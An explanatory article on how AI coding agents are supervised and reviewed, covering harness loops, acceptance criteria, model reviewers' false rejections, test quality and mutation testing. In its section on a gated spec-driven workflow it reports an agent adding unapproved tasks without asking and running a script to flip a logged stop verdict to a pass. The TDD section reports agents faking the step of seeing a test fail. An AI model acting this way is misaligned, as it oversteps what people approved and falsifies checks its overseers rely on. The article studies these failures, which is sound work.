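# Supervisors and Reviewers for AI Coding Agents

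## What it means to supervise and review a coding agent

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. After a developer types a request, the agent changes some lines, runs the program, reads the error messages and changes more lines, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Eventually it stops and reports that the task is done, but that report can be wrong. Supervising and reviewing a coding agent means using something other than its own report to decide whether the work is finished and correct. That may be a suite of automated tests, a second model that reads the changes, a program that controls when the agent may stop, or a person who approves the result. Many arrangements combine several of these and repeat them.

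### The harness and the two loops

A language model alone only produces text. To act on a codebase, it needs a harness, the program that gives it tools and instructions and decides when to call it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline in the sample, needs only about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, the command line, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the extra code in the large systems is for safety, user experience and extensions, and Mini-SWE-Agent's reported benchmark results are in the same range as theirs.

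In the inner loop, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as running a command. The harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In most of the eleven systems, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Some harnesses also set a limit (Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default), while one called Pi has none by design. So the loop usually runs until the agent judges that it has finished, with at most a preset limit as a backup.

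An outer loop starts, checks and restarts whole runs of the inner one. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) describes a person designing the outer loop and handing it to the harness with a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. The memory is stored in files because the model retains nothing between runs. By Macedo's test, an arrangement counts as an outer loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action. A job that sends the same prompt every night, whatever happened the night before, is a scheduled prompt. One pass of checking the work, returning findings and revising is a review round.

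### Worker, reviewer, supervisor

Every arrangement has three roles. The worker produces the change. The reviewer judges the worker's output and returns findings. The supervisor decides whether to accept the work, send it back, stop, or ask a person. A program, a model or a person can fill any of these roles, and sometimes one of them fills two.

| Role | Program | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
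| Worker | A bot that updates library versions | A coding agent | A developer who takes over a fix |
| Reviewer | A test suite | A second model that reads the changed lines | A colleague who reads the changed lines |
| Supervisor | A script that reruns the agent until the tests pass | A model that reads a progress report and writes the next instruction | A maintainer who accepts or declines the change |

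The worker can also review its own output, usually in the same conversation, which is called a self-check. An independent review comes from a separate model call that did not write the code and starts with a fresh context. The critic in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It receives the task and access to the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the worker has been working. It can run its own checks there but has no permission to change the product, and it sends its findings back to the worker to make the repairs.

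People notice the supervisor less because it is often just a few lines of code or a developer pressing a key. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this role alone by keeping the same worker model throughout and changing only what directed it. Whenever the worker handed back control, a temporary copy of it wrote a progress report that cited the worker's earlier turns. A supervising model, which had no coding tools, read the report and either wrote the next assignment or ended the run.

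The unsupervised worker succeeded in 66 of 240 runs, three on each of 80 long tasks. With a fixed program that only restated the goal at every handover, it succeeded in 75. With GPT-5.5, the best of six supervising models, it succeeded in 87, at an estimated $34.68 per run, compared with $9.47 for the fixed program and $2.61 for the worker alone. Two of the six models did worse than the fixed program, and one of those, GLM 5.2, did worse than no supervision, with 58 successes. The gaps are small for 80 tasks, and a different worker might change the order. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a supervising model will beat a simple rule.

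### Checking, judging and deciding

When developers say that something "checks the agent's work", they may mean any of three jobs. The first is running objective checks, such as whether the code compiles and the tests pass. The second is judging whether the change is what the requester asked for, which requires working out what the request implies. The third is deciding whether the work may proceed, which also depends on things that test results and reviews don't cover, such as how much budget is left and how much damage a mistake would do.

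A test suite checks code only against the requirements that someone wrote tests for. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) likewise says that automated tests help verify that code functions, while human review remains crucial for judging whether a solution fits the wider requirements of the system. A model reviewer can do part of that judging, but its verdict is an opinion even when it has the same format as a test result. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that critiques from people or models interpret the results of objective checks and never replace them.

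The same work argues that a loop should end based on verification, not the model's confidence. A loop may also end because further attempts have stopped improving the code, the risk has risen, or a person needs to step in. Macedo asks designers to name the end states in advance (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and never to count an error or an exhausted budget as success. A supervisor that has only the states "done" and "not done" will eventually record a run that gave up as "done".

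Macedo also ranks kinds of check on five levels, by how well they run unattended. Deterministic checks, such as a program's exit code, are at the top, followed by rules applied to the text of the code, delayed evidence from tests or real use, a model acting as judge, and finally a human checkpoint. Macedo read fifty published loops from a public catalogue and recorded which level each chiefly relied on. Thirty-five relied on the top two levels, eleven on a model judge and one on a person. The count shows how people design the loops they choose to share, but doesn't measure how well those loops work. Nor is the ranking one of overall quality, since a person can notice that a deterministic check tests the wrong thing.

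### One round, from request to decision

Suppose the owner of a business application asks a coding agent to "let administrators export the customer list as CSV", a plain-text format that spreadsheet programs can open.

The worker finds the page where administrators see their customers, adds an export button, and creates a new address on the server, `/customers/export`, that returns the list as a file. It downloads the file, sees the right columns and reports success. But it never added a permission check to the address, so any user who calls it directly receives the whole customer list, even though the button appears only on the administrators' page.

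Next the harness runs the tests. The old ones pass because the change broke no existing behavior. The worker has added a test that signs in as an administrator, downloads the file and compares the columns, and it also passes. These results are all correct, but no test signs in as anyone other than an administrator.

The harness then gives the request and the diff (the changed lines) to a reviewer, here a second model with a fresh context. The reviewer interprets the word "administrators" as a restriction and looks for the line that enforces it. It finds none, so it signs in to the sandbox as an ordinary user, calls the address and gets the file. It reports what it did, the file it received, and the refusal it should have received.

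This step makes the round worthwhile. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) breaks a verification loop into four stages: execute the action, observe the result, compare it with the intent, and correct any discrepancy. The paper puts most weight on observation, which has to take a different path from the one that produced the result, because many defects are invisible to the process that created them. The worker had looked at its export only as an administrator, and it saw no defects in that view.

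The worker then adds the permission check and a test that signs in as an ordinary user and confirms that access is refused. The harness reruns the whole suite in case the repair broke something. The supervisor in this example is a short program that submits a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase, reviewed before anyone merges it) if every test passes and no finding is open. Because the change exposes personal data, the program also asks a person to approve it. If a test had failed, the program would have sent the work back for another round, up to a fixed limit.

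The same example shows how a review can go right or wrong:

- False acceptance: passing work that is wrong, as when the reviewer approves the export without its permission check.
- False rejection: objecting to work that is right, as when the reviewer demands a permission check that the server already makes elsewhere.
- Fix: a review that turns failing work into passing work, as this one did.
- Regression: a review that turns passing work into failing work, as when the worker obeys a mistaken finding and locks the administrators out.

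False acceptance and false rejection are errors in the verdict, whereas fix and regression describe what happened to the code. The verdict alone does not determine what happens to the code, because a worker may ignore a false rejection, which then wastes only time, or botch the repair after a correct finding.

### What existing agents have built in

Few coding agents include such a round by default. Barbaste and colleagues found an outer verification loop in two of the eleven systems they studied. In such a loop, a judge or guard outside the agent's own cycle validates completion. OpenHands, an open-source agent, has a `/goal` feature in which a model judges the record of each finished run and either sends the agent another prompt or stops. Hermes, from Nous Research, has a guard that acts when the agent has changed code files and tries to finish without fresh evidence of a check. The harness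 then has the agent keep working instead of accepting its answer as final.

Feeding test results back to the model inside the loop is an older practice. Aider, one of the older agents in the sample, returns style errors and failed tests to the model for up to three corrections by default. Rombaut (2026) examined thirteen open-source agents in *Inside the Scaffold* and counted the cycle of generating, testing and repairing code among five basic building blocks. Eleven of the thirteen agents combined several blocks.

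The count of two out of eleven probably understates what developers run, because it covers only features in the source code, and the newest source available for Claude Code dated from March 2026. A second opinion is often available, but the user has to set it up. Claude Code, for example, has hooks, which are points where a user's own command runs automatically. Zhang and colleagues note that users can attach completion checks to these hooks.

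### A short history

Researchers developed several review loops for language models in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, up to four times. On a test of making programs faster, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 27.3% to 36.0%. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) separated an actor from an evaluator. The evaluator could be a hand-written rule, an exact match with a known answer or another model. The system kept written lessons from each failure for the next attempt. Later studies found limits to what a model can correct without outside evidence. In December, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced *AgentCoder*, in which one model wrote code, another wrote tests without seeing that code, and a Python script ran the tests and returned the errors. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems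 for Software Engineering* (2024), a literature review, lists the usual roles in such teams, including an orchestrator, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester.

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described the two-model version under the name evaluator-optimizer and recommended it for tasks with clear evaluation criteria. Willison's note of the same title pointed out that Anthropic's sample code loops a code-writing prompt with a code-reviewing one until the evaluator approves the code. The phrase "loop engineering" spread in June 2026, after the developer Peter Steinberger told programmers to stop prompting agents and start "designing loops that prompt your agents". The simplest form is the Ralph loop, a script that reruns the same prompt with a fresh context each time. Osmani's blog post *Loop Engineering* (7 June 2026) set out the parts of a fuller loop and called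 the split between the agent that writes and the agent that checks its most useful structural feature. Osmani cautioned that even with this split, an agent saying the work is "done" doesn't prove that it is.

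## Requirements that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can tell from the code what a program does, but not what its owner wanted it to do. In the CSV example, the code that sent the customer list to any caller ran without errors, and the same code would be correct on a site with a public member directory. It was a defect only because the request specified "administrators". A reviewer therefore needs a standard from outside the code, usually a list of acceptance criteria, which are statements of required behavior precise enough for a reviewer to judge whether the code meets them. An automated test is an acceptance criterion written as a program. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with coding agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable.

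### Turning a request into criteria

A checkable criterion specifies who does what and what should happen, and leaves the worker free to choose how to write the code. "The export should work well" is not checkable, since two careful reviewers could look at the same file and disagree. Each criterion should also cover only one behavior. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents obey constraints, compared a model judge with people on 480 checklist items and found 89.4% agreement. Of the disagreements, 41.2% involved items with several parts. The model tended to pass these items when the evidence showed only some of the parts.

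The request "let administrators export the customer list as CSV" might become five criteria:

| Criterion | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator who clicks Export gets a CSV file with one row per customer | Stated | Automated test |
| Anyone else who calls `/customers/export` gets a refusal and no data | Implied by "administrators" | Automated test |
| A company name that contains a comma stays in one column when a spreadsheet program opens the file | Implied by "CSV" | Automated test |
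| An administrator can find the button and tell what it will download | Never stated | Judgment, by a person or model using the page |
| If the administrator has filtered the list, the file contains only the customers on the screen | Never stated | Automated test, once the owner confirms it |

The last criterion is a guess, because some owners would want the filtered list and others the full one. A few lines of code could test either, but neither the worker nor the reviewer can tell from the code which one the owner wants. The supervisor can ask the owner before work starts, or record its own choice as an assumption for the owner to see.

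Agents do worse when they have to infer more of the requirements. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 tasks from company codebases, with 750 criteria in total. To produce the criteria, one automated pass extracted the required behavior from each requirements document without seeing any code, and another listed what an accepted solution had changed without guessing why. A further step reconciled the two lists, and experts checked the result. The agents saw the requirements document but not the criteria. The best agent, running GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 78.1 out of 100 but fully delivered only 6 of the 43 tasks.

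Across eight models, the average score was 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were implicit or derived, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. Document length and the number of changed lines made little difference. This suggests that it may help to write down the implicit and derived criteria before the worker starts, although the study didn't test whether agents do better when they can see them.

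Where an automated check exists, a model's judgment can add to it but shouldn't overrule it. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), a model judge graded 90 trials on whether the code followed a set of architectural rules. In 11 of them, an automated checker found no violation, but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10. The judge had found forbidden connections between services that the checker could not detect by analyzing import statements. In another trial, the judge gave a 10 to code in which the checker had found a violation.

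### A harness that writes its own criteria

Few users will write five criteria for every sentence they type. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a harness in which models write the criteria, and described it in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). Its planner, generator (the worker) and evaluator (the reviewer) are all Claude models with different instructions.

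The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It has instructions to be ambitious about scope and to describe the product and its high-level design rather than technical details, because a wrong detail in the specification would carry over into everything the generator builds on it. In the main example, the prompt asked for a program for making 2D retro games, with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviors for characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner turned this into 16 features spread over ten sprints, or stretches of work. Its additions included music and shareable links. The planner had in effect settled many questions like the one about the filtered list without asking the user.

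A specification at this level is too general to test. So before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract" that defines what "done" means. The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator checks that the generator is about to build the right thing and replies in the same file or a new one. They continue until they agree, and the generator writes no code before then. The contract for the third sprint, on the level editor, had 27 criteria.

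When the generator hands over its work, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots. It checks the contract's requirements by using the application as a user would, and also tests the server's responses and the state of the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint goes back to the generator with detailed findings.

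One criterion, for example, required that dragging with the rectangle tool fill an area with the selected tile. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. It traced the bug to a fill function in the code that did not run properly when the user released the mouse button.

In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but judged them minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable.

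Rajasekaran reports that a single agent given the same prompt took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's game was unplayable because characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. The harness produced a working game with some flaws. For instance, a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped it, and one level had a wall that the player could not get past.

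A later version used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had no sprints, with the evaluator checking the whole application after each build. It produced a browser-based music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The three evaluations cost $10.39 of that, about 8%. In the first, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the worker cannot do the task reliably alone, but is unnecessary overhead on easier work.

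These are case studies by the harness's developer, who also judged the results. The game maker is the only project on which the harness was compared directly with a single agent, and each ran once. The harness also worked from a much larger specification. The single agent was not run with the same specification or a $200 budget, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed.

### Criteria for matters of taste

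Rajasekaran had first tried the pairing of generator and evaluator on web page design, where no test can settle whether the result is good. A model cannot answer consistently whether a page is beautiful, but it can judge whether the page follows stated principles. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both models:

- Design quality: whether colors, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with an identity of its own.
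- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of text sizes are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The evaluator also received examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgment closer to Rajasekaran's. It browsed the live page before each critique. A full run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

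Scores rose over the rounds and then leveled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs, and the phrase "museum quality" made them look more alike. Criteria like these make one person's taste explicit enough to apply repeatedly, and a high score means only that the page suits that taste.

Another method is to compare two versions instead of scoring one. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for web interfaces, uses pass-or-fail criteria for some requirements. For others, a judge compares two versions and gives a verdict of good, same or bad. The judge sees both versions at the same screen size and follows the same steps in each. It needs evidence from running the page to judge behavior.

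### A standard that the user approves

In Rajasekaran's harness, the models agree on the standard between themselves. Abdo and Brom (2026) examined a Claude Code workflow in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* in which the user must approve the standard. The agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each document before the agent starts the next. A reviewer model checks every document against a fixed list of defects for its stage.

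A separate model call then carries out each task and may change only the files listed in that task. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory. It must stop if it finds a change that was not listed in any task.

The study covers nine features in seven projects, ranging from a Fortran solver to books and the paper itself. On first review, the reviewer reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications and all four task lists. Its most frequent objections were technical claims without proof (15 times), subjective acceptance criteria (11) and checks that could not run as written (9). These objections suggest that a document can look like a specification and still give a reviewer little to check. But nobody confirmed that the reported defects were real. Only 5 of the reviewer's 111 reports were clean,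 although its instructions described a clean report as the normal result, so some of the objections may have been unfounded.

Approval also fails if the agent misunderstands the answer. In one book project, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. The users replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which the agent took as consent to replace them. It added four tasks to a list that the users had already approved. When the reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, the agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without asking. The users later ordered it to undo the replacement.

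The main agent recorded 247 file checks, flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped work in four. The model calls that carried out the tasks left only one undeclared change in the project folder. Most of the others came from file-syncing software or from requests users made during the work. After logging one stop, the main agent ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The attempt failed only because the script edited the wrong row.

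Five of the nine features finished with every planned task done. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had no comparison group without the gates. Their logs record how the controls operated, but not whether the controls improved the work. The closest earlier report, by Abenhaim, covers one project in which an agent verified code against a frozen specification in 17 cycles.

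### When the requirements change

Freezing the specification gives the reviewer a stable standard, but users often discover what they want only after trying a first version. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks whose requirements arrive in two to eight stages. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for connectors that reroute while someone drags a shape. The tests for earlier requirements still apply at later stages.

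Twelve models attempted every task in three ways. They completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures along the way. Working in stages gave the agents more turns as well as smaller requests, so the result doesn't show that deciding the standard late is better. Reporting failures also raised token use by 47.2% on average.

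When a request contained previously unavailable information, agents implemented the new behavior on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but getting everything to work together was harder. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed their checks became fully correct within the two corrections allowed. Among requirements that had already worked and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check. A reviewer who looks only at the latest request would miss these regressions, so each review round has to cover every criterion.

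Feng and colleagues also read the records of the unsuccessful runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent had left out a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested a helper function or stand-in instead. One remedy is to phrase criteria as user actions. The criterion "An administrator downloads the file from the customer page" is harder to satisfy with the wrong test than "the CSV function returns the right text".

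In FeatureLoop, later requests add requirements but never reverse earlier ones. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a reversal in a shopping-cart policy, where the design changed a period from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed and every requirement was still linked to a test, but no test checked for 90 days. FeatureLoop's construction rules suggest a safeguard. They required each new test to fail on the previous version of the reference solution and pass on the next, which shows that the test can detect the change.

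### Reviewers that add requirements

Even with a clear standard, a reviewer may object to something that the standard doesn't contain. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude and Codex review each other's programs. They cite evidence from Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, that model reviewers overcorrect, meaning they lean toward rejecting correct code. Jin and Chen took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the description. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

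The results for three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, were as follows:

| Model | Prompt | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
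| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

All three models were stricter when asked for a fix than when asked for yes or no, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected far more correct code. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 false rejections from all five models and three sets of tasks by the reason the model gave. In 48.2% the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it, and in 14.1% it relied on a requirement that the description did not contain. A reviewer of the CSV export would make the second mistake if it rejected the full list because it expected the filtered one.

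These models are old, and the tasks are much smaller than a typical change by a coding agent. Some descriptions are also ambiguous, so a few of the rejections may have been reasonable. The rates probably don't apply to current reviewers, but anyone who asks a reviewer for fixes as well as a verdict should measure whether this makes it reject correct code more often.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. A filter overturned the rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix either behaved the same or failed. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while acceptance of buggy code rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any of the three sets. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which nearly define the right answer. A project with tests that good would need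 the reviewer's verdict less.

Liu and colleagues restricted the judge instead. Their method first finds the code relevant to each criterion. The judge must then cite evidence for every condition, accept any equivalent implementation and add no requirements. An ordinary program combines its answers into a verdict. The method agreed with human annotators on 95.2% of 750 verdicts, compared with 77.6% for a plain model judge. Giving the plain judge the detailed criteria did not help (76.0%). Removing the criteria from the full method lowered its agreement to 70.3%, and letting its judge give a verdict directly, without the checklist, lowered it to 76.3%. The criteria evidently helped only when the judge had to apply them one by one.

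The 95.2% may be somewhat too high, because the annotators saw verdicts and cited evidence while forming their own view. It also combines false acceptances with false rejections, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from less overcorrection. People don't always agree on whether a written criterion is met either. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications written by models, two people independently made 852 judgments of whether a specification met a criterion. They agreed on 89.6%, and a single model judgment agreed with a person on 89.9% on average.

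## What passing tests show and what they miss

A test is an input with an expected result. One test for the CSV export signs in as an administrator, requests `/customers/export` and checks that it returns a file with one row per customer. A program runs the code on that input, compares the actual result with the expected one, and reports a pass or a failure. A test normally gives the same result every time it runs, whereas reviewers sometimes disagree about a written criterion.

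A pass is no evidence about inputs that no test uses, and if the expected result is itself wrong, only wrong code will pass.

### Tests that must change and tests that must not

Two groups of tests check a typical change. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fix or feature works. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass on the old code and must keep passing, because they cover behavior the change should not affect. For the export, "an administrator can download the file" is fail-to-pass, since the old application had no export. "An administrator can open the customer page" is pass-to-pass.

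SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of coding agents, has both groups of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. *GameSWE* (2026) applies the same scheme to code that runs inside games. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has an agent make a series of changes to its own code. The tests for most steps also recheck behavior from earlier steps, so the agent generally can't pass a step if it breaks earlier work.

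SWE-bench also hides its tests from the coding agent. An agent can use visible tests to find and fix failures as it works, but it can also fit its code to those particular tests, so hidden tests measure the result more fairly. Hidden tests lose some of that advantage when the harness reports their results to the agent, even if the agent never sees the test code.

### How results reach the worker

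When a test fails, the test runner usually prints the test's name, the expected and actual results, and the line where the test failed. The harness can return this output to the worker like that of any other command.

The designer of the harness chooses how much of the test output the worker sees. Full logs make the cause of a failure easier to find, but they take up space in the model's limited context window and show the worker which values the tests expect. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), workers could run a hidden test suite but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In the *Zero2Repo* benchmark (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a whole program from a requirements document and gets no results from the hidden tests, which run only after it has submitted its work.

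### A suite that passes on a broken export

Suppose the worker wrote three tests for the original export, which had no permission check:

| Input | Expected result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator requests the export | The file has the right columns | Pass |
| An administrator requests the export with three customers in the database | The file has three rows below the header | Pass |
| An administrator requests the export, and one company name contains a comma | The name stays in one column | Pass |

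These tests run every line of the export code, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of the code that tests execute) reports 100%. An ordinary user can still download the customer list because nobody wrote the code to prevent it. Coverage cannot reveal this omission because it measures only code that exists.

Suppose a more careful worker had included the line `require_admin(user)`, which stops the request unless the user is an administrator, but had written the same three tests. The code would be correct, but the tests would all still pass if a later change deleted that line. Mutation testing finds gaps of this kind by planting a small fault in a copy of the code and running the tests. If they all pass, the fault has survived, and a test is probably missing.

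| Planted fault | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the last customer | A row is missing | Detected |
| Leave out the quotation marks around names | A name with a comma splits into two columns | Detected |
| Delete `require_admin(user)` | Any user can download the file | Survives |

The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the suite detects, here two out of three. The surviving fault turns the correct program back into the original broken one. A fourth test that signs in as an ordinary user and checks for a refusal would detect it.

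The original export had no check for the tool to delete, so the three tests might have earned a perfect score on it. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a change in the code's current behavior, which may differ from what the requester wanted. To find a missing requirement, someone has to take each acceptance criterion, write a version of the program that deliberately violates it, and confirm that the tests fail.

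### Planted faults in practice

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, Birgitta Böckeler describes a chat analytics application for which an agent wrote all the tests with little oversight. One file had 100% statement coverage, but the tests missed 13 faults planted in it. The file had no tests of its own. A broad test of the whole application happened to run the file's code without checking its results.

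Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) reports that mutation testing uncovered a severe vulnerability in a financial protocol, Arkis, that coverage figures had not revealed. The flaw would have let attackers drain funds. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage did not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the suite's size. It also cites evidence that suites that detect planted faults tend to detect real ones.

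Benchmark designers can use planted faults to check their own graders. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared a version of its evaluator built using planted faults with one built without them, and the one built without them passed some incorrect submissions.

The main drawback is computing time, because each planted fault requires rerunning at least some tests. Böckeler started the runs by hand instead of after every change. A model can make the runs more productive by planting faults that the existing tests are likely to miss, as in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026). *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system that writes a new test for each surviving fault. It doesn't check the new tests until the next cycle, because earlier research had found that immediate checks could multiply the use of tokens (the units of text that models process) by up to 7.29.

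### Who writes the tests

The worker wrote both the export's code and its tests, so both missed the same case. Users can write tests themselves for what they expect, but this takes time. A separate agent that sees the request but not the code, like the test writer in AgentCoder, cannot copy mistakes from the code, but it may misread the request in the same way as the worker.

Tests written by coding agents often check little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five agents. In 80.2% of them, the added lines had no explicit check of the output or only a weak one, such as whether a value exists. This figure overstates the problem, because a change to an existing file may add lines to a test that already has a good check elsewhere. Newly created files are better evidence, and the share of them with a strong check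 ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better. But a file counted as having a strong check if it compared a value with an expected one, even if the expected value was wrong.

Agents also use mocks heavily. A mock stands in for another part of a program and returns preset answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks than other contributors were, and warns that tests with mocks may be less effective at checking real interactions. If a test of the export replaces the permission system with a mock that approves everyone, it can never detect that the export fails to refuse users who lack permission.

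Asking a coding agent to write more tests does not necessarily help it solve more tasks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also ran four models with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

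The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, which suggests that the agents used the tests largely to see what the code was doing. The study measured only whether the agent solved its task, and a test that made no difference to that could still catch a regression a year later.

The number of tests also does not indicate their quality. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses planted faults to grade the tests that agents write, and better models wrote fewer, more precise tests.

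### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and repeats. *TDD inside the agent loop*, also on Fowler's site, describes three ways to use TDD with agents. A person can write the tests, the agent can write each failing test for a person to review before the code exists, or the agent can do everything alone. The third way is by far the most common, and the article reports a small trial of it.

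Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a small, a medium and a larger task, sometimes with instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. It usually preferred the ones written without TDD, although a TDD solution ranked first in one batch after the author strengthened the instructions. Mutation scores showed no meaningful difference. On the medium task, the two solutions without TDD scored 84.2% and 89.6%, and the TDD solutions scored between 77.3% and 90.2%. TDD used roughly 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, though many were probably cheap re-reads of earlier text.

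Writing the test first is supposed to prevent tests that merely repeat the code's logic, but in the trial it did not do so reliably. Some tests ran the code a second time to produce the "expected" answer, and one accepted the result of a bug that added a headcount to a total in dollars. At times the agents also skipped or faked the step of running the test and seeing it fail before writing the code. A person who watches a test fail can ask whether it failed for the right reason, but that safeguard is missing when the agent works alone.

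The trial was very small, and a model judged the quality. The three medium batches also shared the same two non-TDD solutions, so the apparent pattern comes from fewer independent runs than three separate batches would provide. The trial gives no reason to use TDD inside the loop, but it doesn't test the two arrangements in which a person writes or reviews the tests.

### Errors in the tests themselves

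Careful authors make mistakes in tests too. For Zero2Repo, models derived requirements and tests from open-source projects. Each task then went through rounds of validation, in which a strong coding agent attempted the task and reviewers checked whether the requirements mentioned every behavior the tests covered and whether the expected results came from a source other than the submitted program. They also ran the suite on programs it should reject, including an empty project and a working solution with planted faults. Any defect led to a repair and another round.

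Yang and colleagues give the number of rounds for the first eleven tasks. One task needed a single round, and the other ten needed two to four. A task left the process only after a round that found no defects, so the first round must have found at least one defect in each of those ten. A program had passed one test suite despite breaking an explicit rule against input and output operations. Another suite had no test that would fail if the program returned the wrong status code.

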